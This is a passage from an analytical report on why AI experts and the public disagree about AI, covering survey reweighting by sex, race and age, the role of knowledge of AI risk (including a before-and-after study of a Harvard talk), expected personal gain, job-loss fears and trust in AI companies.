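| More excited than concerned | 47% | 41.5% | 11% | 36 | 30.5 |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 17.5% | 51% | 36 | 33.5 |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 72.5% | 24% | 52 | 48.5 |
| Highly concerned about less human connection | 37% | 40% | 57% | 20 | 17 |

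After reweighting, between 83% and 93% of each gap remains. The gap in worry about job losses would barely change, because male and female experts had similar views about this. Only about 213 of the experts were women, so the reweighted 49.5% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, but that is much smaller than the gap of more than 30 points.

Female experts were more positive about AI than men in the general public. In Pew's surveys, 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public.

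The size of the adjustment depends on which group is reweighted. If the public had the experts' ratio of men to women, the share expecting a positive effect would rise from 17% to about 20%. That closes 3 points of the gap, compared with 6.5 when the experts are reweighted. The results differ because men and women are 27 points apart among experts but 10 points apart in the public.

The groups differ in race and age as well as sex. Half of the experts were Asian, and 31% of Asian adults in the public survey, which mostly reached English speakers, expected a positive effect. If the public had the experts' racial mix, the share expecting a positive effect would rise from 17% to about 24%, a larger increase than if it had their ratio of men to women. Matching the experts' age mix would raise the share only to about 18%. These changes overlap, so adding them could count the same people twice,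 but even the total would leave most of the gap.

Reweighting doesn't explain why men and women disagree. Female experts may work in different specialisms, or they may have seen more of the harm AI does. In Pew's survey, 50% of male experts and 27% of female experts said the designers of AI took women's experiences and views into account well. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their greatest worry. Men and women outside the field also differ, as Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) found again among American adults in February.

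A survey could compare men and women with the same specialism, seniority and employer. If the difference disappeared, it would have more to do with their jobs than with their sex. The 49.5% calculated for an expert sample with equal numbers of men and women assumes that additional women in the field would think like those already there. Women who now avoid AI research may be more sceptical about it, which would make that figure too high.

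### Knowledge

AI experts and the public disagree about what AI can do. In Pew's surveys, 51% of experts and 19% of the public thought that today's AI would drive people around better than a professional driver. Someone who believes this has good reason to expect fewer road deaths, so the experts' optimism may come partly from different beliefs about the technology.

But people who know more about AI safety can also be more worried. Field found that AI experts who were more familiar with the safety concept of instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Among experts who knew the concept, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others.

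The answers of about eight safety researchers could account for most of that correlation. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If the safety researchers averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged about 1, a realistic spread of answers would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowing the concept made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

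Field attributes some of the scepticism to unfamiliarity with AI risk, but the worry may come first, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. "Knowledge" can therefore mean knowledge of AI risk or of machine learning, and people who know one subject well may know little about the other.

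*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer to showing whether information changes opinions, because it reports the same people's answers before and after an event at Harvard University. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke there for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and the organisers could match the before and after answers of 89.

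The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The midpoints of these bands are 50% and 70%, which news reports could present as the estimates themselves. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change (points) |
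|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' answers changed most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The event probably changed some minds, at least for the evening. But there was no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk on another subject, so the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering twice. Some people may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing a speaker argue for one. Another 40 people answered beforehand but not afterwards, and they may have been less impressed. Soares and Kestin, who wrote up the results, both took part in the event.

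Even with a control group, the study would have measured the effect of one man's case for alarm rather than the effect of knowing more. An equally good speaker on the other side might have lowered the estimates. People who already knew the subject also started with estimates similar to everyone else's. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people worried, although the people who chose to attend were already worried.

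Field's randomised experiment with short readings found no clear effect, but its respondents were mostly experts who read for a few minutes. The Harvard audience heard an hour of live argument, though the people there who knew the most also changed their views very little.

Well-informed people can also disagree widely, as AI specialists and superforecasters still did after months of argument in the forecasting tournament. Ignorance may explain why some people have never considered the danger, but the people Bensinger surveyed all worked on AI risk and presumably knew the main arguments, and their answers still ranged from 2% to 98%.

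Researchers could test how knowledge affects people's estimates of AI risk by randomly assigning them to hear a case for alarm, a case against it, both, or a talk on another topic, then asking for their estimates again after six months. If people who heard both cases changed their estimates in the same direction, whatever they had believed at the start, that would be good evidence that a lack of information had contributed to the disagreement.

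### Personal gain and job losses

People who expect AI to benefit them also tend to expect it to benefit the country. The table compares the two answers for several groups Pew reports.

| Group | AI will benefit me | AI will have a positive effect on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Male experts | 81% | 63% |
| Company experts | 80% | 63% |
| University experts | 75% | 55% |
| Female experts | 64% | 36% |
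| Public: Asian adults | 44% | 31% |
| Public: under 30 | 33% | 21% |
| Public: men | 31% | 22% |
| Public: women | 18% | 12% |
| Public: 65 and over | 16% | 14% |

The two columns rise and fall almost together, and both are much higher for experts than for the public. People who work on AI have reason to expect a personal benefit, since demand for their skills grows with the industry. Expected personal benefit therefore fits the gap between experts and the public much better than employer or sex does.

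This is only a correlation. Expecting to benefit from AI may make people optimistic about the country, but people who think AI will be very good for everyone will expect to benefit themselves. The table also compares groups, and individuals within a group may not follow the same pattern. The two opinions differed among female experts, nearly two-thirds of whom expected to benefit personally, while only about a third expected the country to benefit.

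Fear of losing work doesn't fully explain the public's worry either. Pew found that in 2024, 59% of Americans aged 65 or over, most of whom have retired, were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 39% of adults under 30. Polls in 2026 have often found young people more negative than older ones, so fear of losing work may explain more of the worry now than it did in 2024.

People can also see a similar risk but feel differently about it, as experts and the public did about job losses in the German study. They could have different values, such as how much importance they give to work. They could also have different expectations about who would lose their job, and job losses are easier to accept when they happen to somebody else.

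A study could follow workers in similar jobs when only some of their employers introduced AI. If opinions of AI worsened mainly among people whose work was at risk, exposure would be a likely cause. To measure values separately, researchers would have to describe a specific outcome, including what happened to the people who lost their jobs, and ask people only how good or bad it would be.

### Trust

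Distrust of AI companies can't be the main reason the public is more negative than university experts, because Pew found almost identical levels of it in both groups. The public and experts as a whole differed only slightly more than that in their trust in the government to regulate AI.

Trust may still affect how individuals respond to particular claims. Someone who thinks chief executives exaggerate the danger to sell their products will learn little from an executive's warning, and someone who suspects them of hiding the danger will learn little from their reassurance. Two such people could follow the same news and end up disagreeing more. None of these surveys tested this, but an experiment could, by showing people the same warning randomly attributed to a company, a university or a government institute. If the attribution changed people's estimates of the risk, trust would be a cause.
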